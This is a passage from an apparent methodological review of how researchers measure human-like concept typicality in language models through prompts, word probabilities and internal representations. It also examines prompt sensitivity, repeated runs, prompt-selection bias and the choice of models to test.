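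Le Mens and colleagues gave models short descriptions of books and asked how typical each was of a given genre, from 0 to 100. Half of the 1,000 books in the mystery set were mysteries. GPT-4's correlation of 0.90 with the human ratings partly reflects this mixture, because a model can achieve a high correlation just by rating mysteries above other books. Among the mysteries alone, the correlation was 0.69. For romance, it fell from 0.91 to 0.66. Pooling raised the correlation here, whereas it lowered it in the example with birds and tools. The correlations within a category are the ones to compare with Heyman and Heyman's, and they are much closer to GPT-3.5's 0.63 than the pooled correlations are.

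The same prompt failed with GPT-3. When the researchers asked it how typical tweets by members of Congress were of each party, more than 90 percent of its answers were 50. But they report excellent results after further training curie, a GPT-3 model whose answers had been unusable. That training may have taught curie something about the categories, so the improvement doesn't prove that it already had the knowledge. Still, the results show that useless answers to a prompt are weak evidence that a model represents concepts poorly.

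*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by scoring the same models in two ways on the same triplets. It used the version of the task with a fixed reference word, and at least 17 people had answered each triplet. For the internal score, the researchers took whichever of the other two words had the higher cosine similarity to the reference as the model's choice. For the other score, they asked the model to choose. The figures below show how often these choices matched the human majority for instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests).

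| Model | Internal similarity, best layer | Prompted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Individual people agreed with the majority 82 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Llama-3.2-1B's answers to prompts would suggest that it couldn't identify which words are similar, even though its internal activity would suggest that it could do so nearly as well as a person. Invalid answers can't explain this difference, since they made up only 1 percent of that model's answers. In the larger models, answers and internal activity gave about the same scores.

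Studies of grammar and meaning have found a similar gap between prompts and probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compares the probabilities a model assigns to words and sentences with its answers to three kinds of question about them. According to *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), earlier work found that probabilities gave better results than prompts in smaller models and that prompts improved as models grew. We would expect this if, to answer a prompt correctly, a model must have learned the relevant information and also be able to interpret the question and answer in the requested form. Small models may lack that second ability.

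The 2026 paper also warns against treating the more accurate method as the better one. Prompts and probabilities may test different abilities, roughly comprehension and production. If so, a full account needs both. For typicality, this means a rating of 9 out of 10 and a high probability for "bird" are separate findings.

### How close a word lies to its category

Shani and colleagues used 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from Rosch's 1975 ratings and two similar data sets from the 1970s. They collected two vectors (lists of numbers) for each item. The first came from the model's input layer, a fixed table that supplies a vector for each token before any other processing. The second came from the later layers as the model processed a sentence such as "This is a robin." If a word spanned several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

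The researchers first tested whether the vectors fall into human categories. They used an algorithm called *k-means* to divide the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. It starts with provisional centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The researchers then measured how well the clusters agreed with the human categories using *adjusted mutual information*, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when the two are identical. The average score across models, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

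The text gives an average of about 0.45 for the input layer, but no individual model in the appendix's table scores above 0.29. The same table contains negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so at least one column is probably mislabelled. All the models may still have done better than chance, but the exact figures for the input layer are unreliable.

For typicality, they computed the cosine similarity between the vector for each item (such as "robin") and the vector for its category name ("bird"), then calculated the Spearman correlation between these similarities and the human ratings. At the input layer, with Rosch's 1975 ratings, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.16 for most large models that generate text. It was 0.35 for Word2Vec, a set of word embeddings from 2013.

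The captions of the results tables describe the measurement differently from the text. They compare each item with the centre of the category's items instead of the category's name, and they treat a higher human score as meaning a less typical item. A positive correlation would then mean disagreement with people. The text treats positive correlations as agreement, so the captions are probably wrong, but anyone repeating the study would have to settle this first. The correlations also seem to pool all the categories, because the tables mark a correlation of 0.086 as significant. That would require more than 500 items, and no single category has more than 60. Roberts and colleagues' objection to pooled probabilities therefore applies here too, since some category names may lie closer to all of their members than others do.

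### Whether the input layer holds the concept

A large model does most of its processing after the input layer, so its input vectors may hold little of the information it uses to answer a question. The problem is worse when a word is split into several tokens, and Llama models split each item into 2.19 tokens on average. If "ostrich" becomes "ostr" and "ich", its input vector is the average of two vectors that the model also uses for fragments of other words, and only later layers can combine them into a representation of the bird. Word2Vec has one vector for each whole word and was trained to make those vectors useful on their own, which may be why it does so well on this test.

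Splitting can't be the whole explanation. Google's Gemma models split the items into 1.65 tokens on average, the same as BERT, but most of their correlations with Rosch's ratings are around 0.1, compared with 0.28 for BERT. Shani and colleagues also state that the number of tokens did not correlate with their results.

They answer the objection mainly by testing later layers. For each model, they chose the layer whose clusters best matched human categories, put the category name in the same sentence as the items, and measured typicality at that layer. The correlations stayed low, rising from 0.10 to 0.14 for Llama 3 8B and falling from 0.16 to 0.02 for Llama 3 70B. The weak result is therefore not limited to the input layer.

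But this is only one later layer, chosen for a different purpose. A layer that separates birds sharply from tools may do so by placing all the birds close together, which would blur the differences between a robin and a penguin. Shani and colleagues argue that layers which separate categories well preserve typicality badly. Their tables support this for BERT and for the text half of the image model CLIP, but not for models that generate text. Of the 24 text-generating models with correlations to Rosch's 1975 ratings at both layers, 13 had a higher correlation at the clustering layer than at the input layer.

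The surrounding sentence also affects the result. Most current models read from left to right, so when Llama processes "robin" in "This is a robin", no earlier word indicates that the question is about birds. A prompt asking for a rating names the category first. The low correlations show that Llama's internal representation of "robin" in a neutral sentence is only weakly related to its typicality as a bird. The model may still work out the typicality when prompted for it.

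An older result suggests that internal activity can do better. Heyman and Heyman cite work by Renner and colleagues, who used vectors from words in context and separated the senses of each word, such as orange the fruit and orange the colour. On the same English-language norms on which ChatGPT scored 0.63, their best predictor averaged 0.55. They had some freedom to choose the best predictor afterwards, so 0.55 is probably too high, but it is still far above the figures Shani and colleagues obtained for much larger models.

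### The compression score

The most striking claim in *From Tokens to Thoughts* is that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of meaning. It rests on a score that adds two costs for any way of dividing items into clusters:

*L* = complexity + β × spread

Complexity is the number of bits that knowing an item's cluster gives you, on average, about which item it is. For *N* items in clusters of sizes *n₁*, *n₂* and so on, it is log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *nₖ* log₂ *nₖ*. It ranges from 0, when all the items are in one cluster, to log₂ *N*, when every item has its own. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its cluster, so it falls as the clusters get smaller. The weight β, which the researchers set to 1, determines how much spread counts towards the total. A lower total means a better compromise between having few clusters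 and having tight ones.

The models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues concluded that models tend towards statistical compactness, while people keep less efficient categories because these help them reason flexibly.

The comparison is seriously flawed because k-means searches for the clusters with the least spread, and spread is one of the two quantities the score penalizes. Human categories, by contrast, come without coordinates, so measuring their spread requires vectors from a model.

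Suppose a model places six animals on a line according to how much time they spend in water: robin 0, sparrow 1, flying fish 2, penguin 5, salmon 6, trout 7. People divide them into three birds and three fish. The birds are at 0, 1 and 5, so their centre is 2, and the fish are at 2, 6 and 7, so their centre is 5. The squared distances from the centre add up to 14 for each group, so the spread is 28/6 = 4.67. K-means puts the first three animals in one cluster and the last three in the other, which gives a spread of 4/6 = 0.67. Both divisions have two groups of three, so each has a complexity of log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit. Adding spread and complexity gives a score of 5.67 for the human categories and 1.67 for the model's clusters. This difference shows that the model's space doesn't match the human categories. It doesn't show how efficiently people store concepts, because the penguin might be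 next to the robin in a space that reflected human judgements.

With an equal number of clusters, the models' clusters were almost certain to score at least as well as the human categories. K-means never increases the spread when it starts from the human categories, so there is always a k-means solution with no more spread than the human one. The human categories could still score better by being less complex, but Rosch's ten categories are nearly equal in size, which makes their complexity almost as high as possible. The formula gives them 3.319 bits, and the maximum for ten clusters is 3.322. The model's clusters can therefore lose at most 0.003 bits on complexity, while any reduction in spread improves their score.

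None of the checks in the appendices removes this advantage. Clustering agreement was stable across different random starts for k-means. Among models with matched training data, those that read a whole text at once still did better than those that read from left to right. The researchers also varied β, which changes the weight given to spread, but k-means still minimises spread. They reasonably caution that their measures are one lens among many and do not capture all of human conceptual thought, but this does not address the advantage.

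Shani and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the score and 13 models' results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They take this as a hint that human inefficiency serves flexibility, but the result is at least as consistent with the score measuring something unimportant. The score also adds complexity, measured in bits, to spread, measured in squared distances. Doubling every number in a model's vectors would quadruple the spread and leave the complexity unchanged, so different models' scores are comparable only if their vectors share a common scale.

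A fairer test would measure the spread of human categories in a space built from human judgements, such as the THINGS embedding, and the spread of a model's own categories in the model's space. Researchers would need to get the model's categories by asking it to sort the items, because using k-means would restore the same advantage. Other work on compression also casts doubt on a general contrast between efficient models and inefficient people. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) argue that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same principle that makes human categories efficient, although some of the models they tested settled on simpler systems.

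The objection applies only to the compression score. The typicality correlations don't involve k-means at the input layer, and the agreement between clusters and human categories is a fair measure of how well a model's space matches those categories.

### Layer, pooling and similarity measure

Studying internal activity requires choosing a layer, a way to combine tokens and a measure of similarity. Each choice can change the result even if the model stays the same.

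No single layer is best in every model. Linhardt and colleagues found that agreement with people rose fairly steadily through most of the layers of OpenELM-1.1B, a small model from Apple, but had two separate peaks in Gemma2-2B. Many studies therefore test every layer and report the best result. This inflates the reported agreement, because the best layer scores highest partly by chance.

The size of the inflation depends mostly on the number of items. Suppose a model has 30 layers and its true correlation with human typicality is zero in all of them. With 48 items, as in the smallest data set that Shani and colleagues used, chance produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The highest of 30 independent values will on average be about two standard deviations above zero, so the "best layer" will have a correlation of about 0.30. With 552 items, it will have a correlation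 of about 0.09. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero.

In the triplet study, choosing the best-scoring layer inflates the result only slightly. Linhardt and colleagues used 2,539 triplets, so chance moves each layer's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and choosing the best of many layers would add only about two. This can't explain the 32-point gap between Llama-3.2-1B's internal score and the score for its answers. In a smaller study, researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one half of the items and reporting the result on the other half, or by fixing the layer in advance and publishing the results for all layers.

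*Pooling* turns the vectors of several tokens into one. A model that reads from left to right has seen the whole word "ostrich" only when it reaches the word's last token. Averaging the word's tokens therefore mixes in a vector computed when the model had seen only "ostr". Averaging over the whole sentence adds the vectors for "This is a", which are the same for every item and make the items look more alike. Shani and colleagues compared four pooling methods and eight sentences in eight models, and chose the average over the word's tokens because it gave the most consistent results. They compared the methods on clustering agreement, so their result doesn't show that the same method is best for typicality.

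Cosine similarity uses every number in a vector, so one large number that is irrelevant to the question can reverse a ranking. Suppose the vectors are (10, 2, 0) for "bird", (5, 2, 0) for "robin" and (10, 1, 1) for "penguin", and the first number reflects how common a word is. The cosine with "bird" is 0.98 for "robin" and 0.99 for "penguin", so the penguin seems slightly more typical. Without the first number, the cosine is 1 for "robin" and 0.71 for "penguin".

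Real embeddings can be just as misleading. Le Mens and colleagues averaged the vectors of each category's members and measured an item's typicality by the cosine between its vector and that average. They did this with BERT and with ada-002, an OpenAI text-embedding model from 2022.

| Embedding | Typicality as a mystery | Typicality as a Democratic tweet |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| ada-002 | 0.76 | 0.11 |

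Measured by cosine similarity, ada-002 looks far better than BERT on books and far worse on tweets. Le Mens and colleagues infer from the 0.11 correlation that ada-002 does not represent the Democratic Party as their participants did. But when they trained a classifier to predict a politician's party from the same ada-002 embeddings, its probabilities correlated at 0.66 with the human ratings. So the embeddings did contain information about what makes a tweet typical of Democrats, but cosine similarity did not capture it.

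Some results do not depend on the measure, such as the stability that Xu and colleagues found. But changing the statistic can matter as much as changing the measure. Linhardt and colleagues found that internal similarities predicted which word most people would choose nearly as well as a person does, but only weakly predicted how divided people were.

### What a probe or a similarity score leaves open

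The classifier that Le Mens and colleagues trained on ada-002's embeddings is a *probe*, a small model that learns to read a property from another model's vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is available in the vectors, but not whether the model itself organises the information as the probe does, because the probe also learns from its training data. This probe was trained on about a million tweets labelled by party, and much of its information about Democrats could have come from them.

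The danger is greatest when there are few items. A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's vector by a weight and adds up the results. If the vector has more numbers than there are items, the probe can almost always reproduce any set of ratings exactly, even random ones. Large models have thousands of numbers in each vector, and Rosch's ratings cover 565 items.

A probe therefore needs controls. The most basic is to test it on items, and preferably whole categories, that were left out of its training. A probe that has learned typicality from birds and fruit should also work for furniture. A second control is to shuffle the human ratings among the items and retrain the probe. If it still does well, the result comes from the probe's flexibility. A third is to train the probe on simpler vectors, such as those from Word2Vec or an untrained copy of the model, to find out how much the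 trained model adds.

A similarity score avoids this problem because it involves no training, but it doesn't show whether the model can make the comparison itself. In the triplet study, the researchers computed the two cosines and picked the larger, so the model never had to compare them. Llama-3.2-1B's 80 percent therefore shows only that a simple procedure can extract human-like choices from its vectors. The model's prompted answers were no better than guessing, which suggests that it might not be able to do so itself. *Formalizing Latent Thoughts* describes a related problem in research on the vectors that models use in reasoning, where the usual evaluations can't show whether a representation is poor or the model processes it poorly.

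An intervention, like those of Xu and colleagues on naming, can test whether a model uses a structure. For typicality, researchers could find the direction in the model's activity that best separates typical from atypical birds, then shift the activity for "penguin" towards the typical end while the model answers. If the model uses this direction, it should rate penguins as more typical and generalise more readily from penguins to all birds, but its answers about where penguins live should stay the same. A shift of equal size in a random direction should have much less effect.

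Even within one model, similar answers can have different causes. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, grouped a model's possible continuations of a text both by their meaning and by the internal processes that produced them. They found continuations with similar meanings but different mechanisms, and others with different meanings but similar mechanisms. They used interventions to check that their groups had real effects on the output. Two models, or a model and a person, could likewise give the same typicality ratings through different mechanisms.

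### Matching the route to the claim

Prompted ratings are the natural choice for a claim that a model's answers match people's, because the model gets the same question as the participants. They are often the only option when a developer keeps a model's internal activity private. Shani and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5 and Claude because they couldn't access those models' internal activity. High agreement supports a claim about answers to that question, but low agreement supports a claim about the model's knowledge only if the researcher has shown that the model can do the task, for instance by having it rate something easy on the same scale.

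Measuring word probabilities doesn't require a model to follow instructions, so it suits small models and models without instruction tuning. Probabilities also separate items more finely than ratings do, since a model asked for ratings may give half the list 8 out of 10. They support the claim that typicality affects which words a model predicts next, provided that the model does clearly better than a count of short word sequences. A weak effect is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because people rarely write down what is obvious.

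Claims that a model's internal structure resembles that of people need evidence from internal activity, not just from answers or word probabilities. A high correlation at a layer fixed in advance, with controls if a probe is used, supports such a claim. Only an intervention supports the further claim that the structure guides the model's answers. A low correlation is much weaker evidence against resemblance, because it applies to only one layer, one way of pooling and one measure of similarity. The results of Shani and colleagues show that typicality is hard to read from the cosine between a word and its category name, but not that the models lack it.

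None of these studies tested answers, word probabilities and internal activity in the same model against the same human ratings. Doing so with an open model would take little more work than any of these studies did, and it would show how much of the range from 0.02 to 0.90 comes from the choice of measure alone.

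## Wording the prompt and repeating the test

A researcher who asks a model for typicality ratings has to word the question and choose how many times to ask it. Rosch gave the same instructions to 209 students, so differences in how they understood them partly averaged out. A study that gives one model a single prompt has no such averaging, so if the model responds oddly to that prompt, every item may be affected.

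### Six ways to vary a prompt

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | How typical a fruit is an olive? | How good an example of a fruit is an olive? |
| Answer format | A number from 1 to 7 | A letter from A to G |
| Option order | Is a penguin more like a robin or a salmon? | Is a penguin more like a salmon or a robin? |
| Examples | None | Two vegetables with their ratings |
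| Persona | None | You are a student in a psychology experiment. |
| Room to reason | The number only | An explanation, then the number |

Some rewordings change the question. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* describes a triplet task with 46 round objects, such as fruit and balls. Compared with a neutral prompt, asking Gemma 2 27B to judge by kind raised the correlation between the structure from its answers and that of people who judged by kind from 0.72 to 0.82. Asking it to judge by size raised the correlation with people who judged by size from 0.50 to 0.63. In the two other models, asking for size did not improve the match with people's size judgements. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models respond differently from people to small rewordings that change the meaning.

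*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they keep the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring the same. By this rule, switching the answer format from numbers to letters creates a separate experimental condition, and a researcher should not simply average results across the two formats.

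### How much the prompt changes the answers

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. For each kind of change, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on the worst version, averaged over the tests.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
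| Typos, odd spacing and similar | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical change has a smaller effect. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it less stable. Paraphrases hardly affected Claude or Llama, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer. GPT-5 handled extra characters well and paraphrases badly, while Llama did the opposite, so each model needs its own prompt check.

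Vague prompts cause much of the variation. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten prompts without instructions to ten that stated the task and the allowed answers. On MMLU, the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 14.4 points across the vague prompts and 0.6 across the clear ones. On a news-sorting task, however, clear instructions often lowered accuracy. Adding two solved examples per answer option also reduced the variation. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, it cut the standard deviation across vague prompts from 20.7 points to 2.4.

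The scoring method can also exaggerate the effect of a prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored a science test by comparing the probabilities of the answer labels, changing the labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models, and Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. When another model read the written answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and the average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

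But the average can stay stable even when individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of the answers, and for 27 percent of the questions, whether the model was right still depended on the template. This matters for concept research because an embedding depends on how a model answers each triplet, not only on how many answers match people's.

The order of the options can affect a model's answer even when nothing else changes. Messing cites a 2024 finding that small changes in the order of answer choices moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard. In a triplet task with a fixed reference, a researcher can ask every question with the two options in both orders and check how often the choice stays the same.

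Giving a model a persona may not make its answers more consistent. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) asked models yes/no questions based on 693 questionnaire statements. A consistent model should reverse its answer when a statement is negated. Adding a persona made models less consistent on average, even when the persona was only "You are a normal person". These models are old, and one of them, Falcon-7B, went from always giving a valid answer to never giving one when a single space was added after the final colon.

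Giving Claude Opus 4.5 room to reason raised its accuracy in the experiments by Romanou and colleagues, but made it only slightly more stable. The average loss in accuracy from typos, missing words and extra spaces fell from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Prompt changes tend to matter less on tasks that a model has mastered. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models under 24 settings each and counted an answer as consistent only if it was the same in all 24. Accuracy explained 92 percent of the variation in consistency. The models judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly at least 95 percent of the time, and were consistent on 81 to 94 percent of the reviews. In a concept test, models will therefore probably give stable answers about whether a robin is a bird, and less stable ones about whether an olive is a fruit.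 People also change their minds about borderline cases, so some instability there is human-like.

### When the prompt decides which model is better

*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with five classic experiments on memory and executive function, which includes abilities such as switching between rules and ignoring distractions. In one task, the model sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. In another, it responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the letters around it. The researchers did not let the models reason before answering, because the original experiments force people to answer quickly.

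The researchers combined three paraphrases of the instructions with ten layouts to make 30 prompts. The model that did better on one prompt could do worse on another. To measure how often this happened, they started from a prompt on which one model led by at least a set margin, such as 10 points, and switched to another prompt. They counted a reversal if the other model then led by at least the same margin.

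Suppose model A leads model B by 15 points on the first prompt, trails by 12 on the second and trails by 5 on the third. Only the first two prompts can be starting points, because the gap on the third is too small. Switching between the first and second prompts reverses the result in either direction, but switching from either of them to the third does not. Two of the four switches are reversals, so the measure is 0.5.

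For Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the measure was 0.16 at the 10-point threshold. This means that if one prompt gives either model a 10-point lead, another prompt has about a one in six chance of giving the other model a lead at least as large. Some of these reversals may be due to chance rather than the prompt, because the letter task had only 32 strings, so three or four answers make a 10-point difference. Running each prompt twice and calculating the same measure between the repeats would show how often reversals happen when the wording stays the same.

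Other recent comparisons show unstable rankings. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt altered the order of six open models in 63 percent of cases, counting even a swap between two neighbours. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests novelty in models' outputs, compared rankings across six wordings of its prompt. The correlation between rankings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording the instructions to an AI judge also changed rankings, moving GPT-4o between first and third place among four models on a factual task.

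Averaging over many prompts largely solves this problem. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed the MMLU answers of 15 models to 100 prompt variants and found that ranking the models by average score gave stable results. The ranking varied more between subjects, such as virology and clinical knowledge, than between prompts. A study with many prompts can still mislead if it covers only a few categories.

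### A thousand runs of one model

Running a model again costs little, so a study can easily collect thousands of answers. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each, at a temperature of 1, which normally allows answers to vary. In six of the studies, however, the answers to a key question were identical or nearly so, even though the questions covered matters on which people differ widely, such as politics and moral dilemmas. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because GPT-3.5 answered as if these questions had one right answer.

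In one of the six studies, GPT-3.5 identified as politically conservative in 99.6 percent of runs. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer choices, it identified as liberal in 99.3 percent. Each set of runs is evidence only about how GPT-3.5 responds to one version of the question, even though the answers within each set were almost unanimous.

A thousand people who rate an olive differ in what they know and how they understand the question, so their average gives information about a population. Running a prompt a thousand times is more like asking one person a thousand times and erasing their memory after each answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that the runs may be independent samples of a model's possible answers to a prompt, but they are not independent participants. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025)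 recommends basing the sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, rather than on the number of answers.

Low variation also inflates effect sizes. A common measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers, so it grows as the answers become more alike. One of the 14 studies asked how generous a gift seemed. In a large replication with people, *d* was 0.78, but with GPT-3.5 it was 9.25, probably in large part because its answers hardly varied. A typicality study that treats runs as participants could report an enormous effect if the model rates one fruit 8 and another 9 almost every time.

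GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects in published experiments, often with larger effects than people showed. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) identifies temperature as one cause of the reduced variation.

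Open-ended tasks produce more variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) analyses 12,000 lists of uses for plastic bottles and attributes 11 to 34 percent of the variance in scores to differences between runs of the same model and prompt. This variation may not resemble the variation among people. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) describes a word-fluency task in which the prompt gave the number of words a particular participant had produced, but 12 of the 45 model configurations, including Claude 4.6 Opus, still produced clearly too many. Repeated runs are therefore probably more useful for feature listing than for ratings, but they do not replace participants in either case.

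### The error that repeated runs leave behind

Suppose a model answers 400 triplets and gives the same answer as most people on 80 percent of them. If each match scores 100 and each mismatch 0, the average score is 80 and the standard deviation is 40 points. The usual formula for the error of an average divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of items, which gives 40/√400 = 2 points.

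This formula leaves out the prompt. Suppose the average would also vary from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Messing's method squares each standard deviation, divides it by the number of items or prompts sampled, and adds up the results. Without the smaller terms for interactions, the formula is:

error = √(40²/items + 8²/prompts)

| Items | Prompts | Calculation | Error in points |
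|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | √(4 + 64) | 8.2 |
| 4,000 | 1 | √(0.4 + 64) | 8.0 |
| 400 | 16 | √(4 + 4) | 2.8 |

With one prompt, the usual formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 76 to 84, but the correct interval is about 64 to 96. Running that prompt a thousand times would reduce only the chance variation between runs, which is part of the 4 in the first row, and would leave the variance of 64 between prompt wordings unchanged.

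A researcher can test sixteen prompts without collecting sixteen times as many answers. Splitting the 400 triplets at random among the prompts, 25 to each, still gives an error of about 2.8. This works for an overall average but not for comparing individual items. If the model rates the fig under one prompt and the banana under another, a difference between the ratings could come from the prompts.

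Using more items can make a misleading result look more certain. Messing tested this by having AI judges score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With one judge, one prompt and 2,000 matches, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78 percent of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that judge and prompt.

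Not every test has a standard deviation as large as 8 points. Four prompts that Messing used for MMLU gave accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 percent, so adding more prompts there would help little. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which led to longer answers, many of which the software cut off. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the error variance from about 3 to 70 percent. A small pilot with several prompts can show whether a study would benefit from adding more.

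A comparison between two models is less prone to this error if both receive the same prompts. If a prompt lowers both models' scores by 8 points, the gap between them stays the same. The gap changes only when a prompt affects the models differently, and these differences cause the reversals described above.

### Choosing a prompt after seeing the results

Suppose a model lacks a concept but passes the test for it on 30 percent of prompts because some wordings happen to suit it. If a researcher tries ten independent prompts and reports the best one, the probability that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so the model will appear to have the concept about 97 percent of the time. Requiring it to pass at least six of the ten would reduce this to about 5 percent. Similar prompts tend to pass or fail together, which would lower the 97 percent figure.

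Reporting only the best-scoring prompt also inflates scores. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 8 points and follow a normal distribution, the best of ten prompts will on average score about 12 points above the mean. Choosing the best of many layers causes the same bias, but prompts are even easier to add.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measures how often the choice of model and prompt can produce a false finding in research that uses models to label texts. When there was no true difference between two groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference in 94 percent of cases. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70 percent.

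Readers can't easily detect such selection. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that rerunning the published prompt may well reproduce the result, because the researcher chose the prompt that produced it. The paper proposes fixing the analysis in advance and running it on the next model released, since nobody can have tuned the prompt for that model. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) stresses the simpler safeguard of reporting how many prompts failed.

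One widely cited prompting effect proved much smaller when researchers tested more than the best prompt. EmotionPrompt adds phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to a prompt, and its inventors claimed a relative improvement of 115 percent. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, found that this claim relied on the best of 11 phrases. The average improvement across all the phrases was 4.4 percent on the same group of tasks. When they tried the method on six models and 750 reasoning questions, the gain was about 1 percent and not statistically significant.

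They also failed to replicate most of the other effects they tested. Giving the model an expert role improved accuracy by about 1 percent, and asking it to think step by step made no difference on average. Repeating the question helped only the two Llama 3 models. Newer models often reason without being asked, so the step-by-step result doesn't mean that reasoning is useless. GPT-4o's answers already averaged 531 characters without the instruction. An instruction that helped older models may therefore make no difference to newer ones.

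### One fixed prompt, the best prompt or a sample

A single fixed prompt can stay closest to the human experiment. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* used only one item order for its models because the human participants had seen only one. If researchers write the prompt before they see any results, they can't select it for its outcome. But identical wording doesn't guarantee an identical task, since a detail that people ignore may change a model's answers. The result also applies only to that prompt, and researchers can't estimate from it how much another prompt would change the answers.

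Supporters of using the best prompt argue that a poor one may fail to bring out knowledge the model has. Pecher and colleagues found evidence for this by training probes on models' internal activity. Vague prompts had only a small effect on what the probes could read, and the problems they caused arose mainly in the final layers. Psychologists also revise their instructions until participants understand them, so it seems unfair to deny a model the same help.

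Choosing a prompt is difficult because a good result may come from a lucky choice of items or wording. Testing the prompt on new items removes luck with the items, but a wording that happens to suit the model will probably suit it on the new items too. Researchers can more safely choose a prompt by a criterion other than agreement with people on the main test, such as whether the model gives valid answers and rates an apple as a better fruit than a hammer.

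Testing a sample of prompts supports the broadest claim, that a result holds across reasonable ways of asking, and it is the only one of the three approaches that measures the prompt error. But nobody can say exactly which prompts count as reasonable, so an average may include prompts that no careful researcher would use, or it may cover too narrow a range. In several of these studies, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which may resemble one another more than prompts by different researchers would.

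For most claims about concepts, a sample of prompts is still the best choice, provided that the researcher writes the prompts in advance, drops those that fail on obvious cases and reports the result for every prompt that remains. A single prompt is enough for a claim about how a model answers one question. The best-performing prompt can support the claim that a model can give human-like answers, if the study also reports how many prompts the researcher tried.

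## Choosing which models to test

Even a good sample of prompts only shows how one model answers, yet papers often draw conclusions about language models in general after testing one or two. Suresh and colleagues tested GPT-3 and two FLAN models. Du and colleagues made a claim about multimodal models but collected a full set of answers from only one, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0.

If two models picked at random both pass a test for human-like concepts, more than three quarters of all models could still fail it. Even if only 22 percent of models could pass, two random picks would both pass about one time in twenty (0.22² ≈ 0.05). By the usual 5 percent standard, 22 percent is therefore the lower limit on the share of models that would pass. Ten passes out of ten would raise that limit to 74 percent (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). These limits assume random selection, but researchers pick models that are famous,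 cheap or easy to run, so even ten may not represent the rest.

### Seventy-seven models on one task

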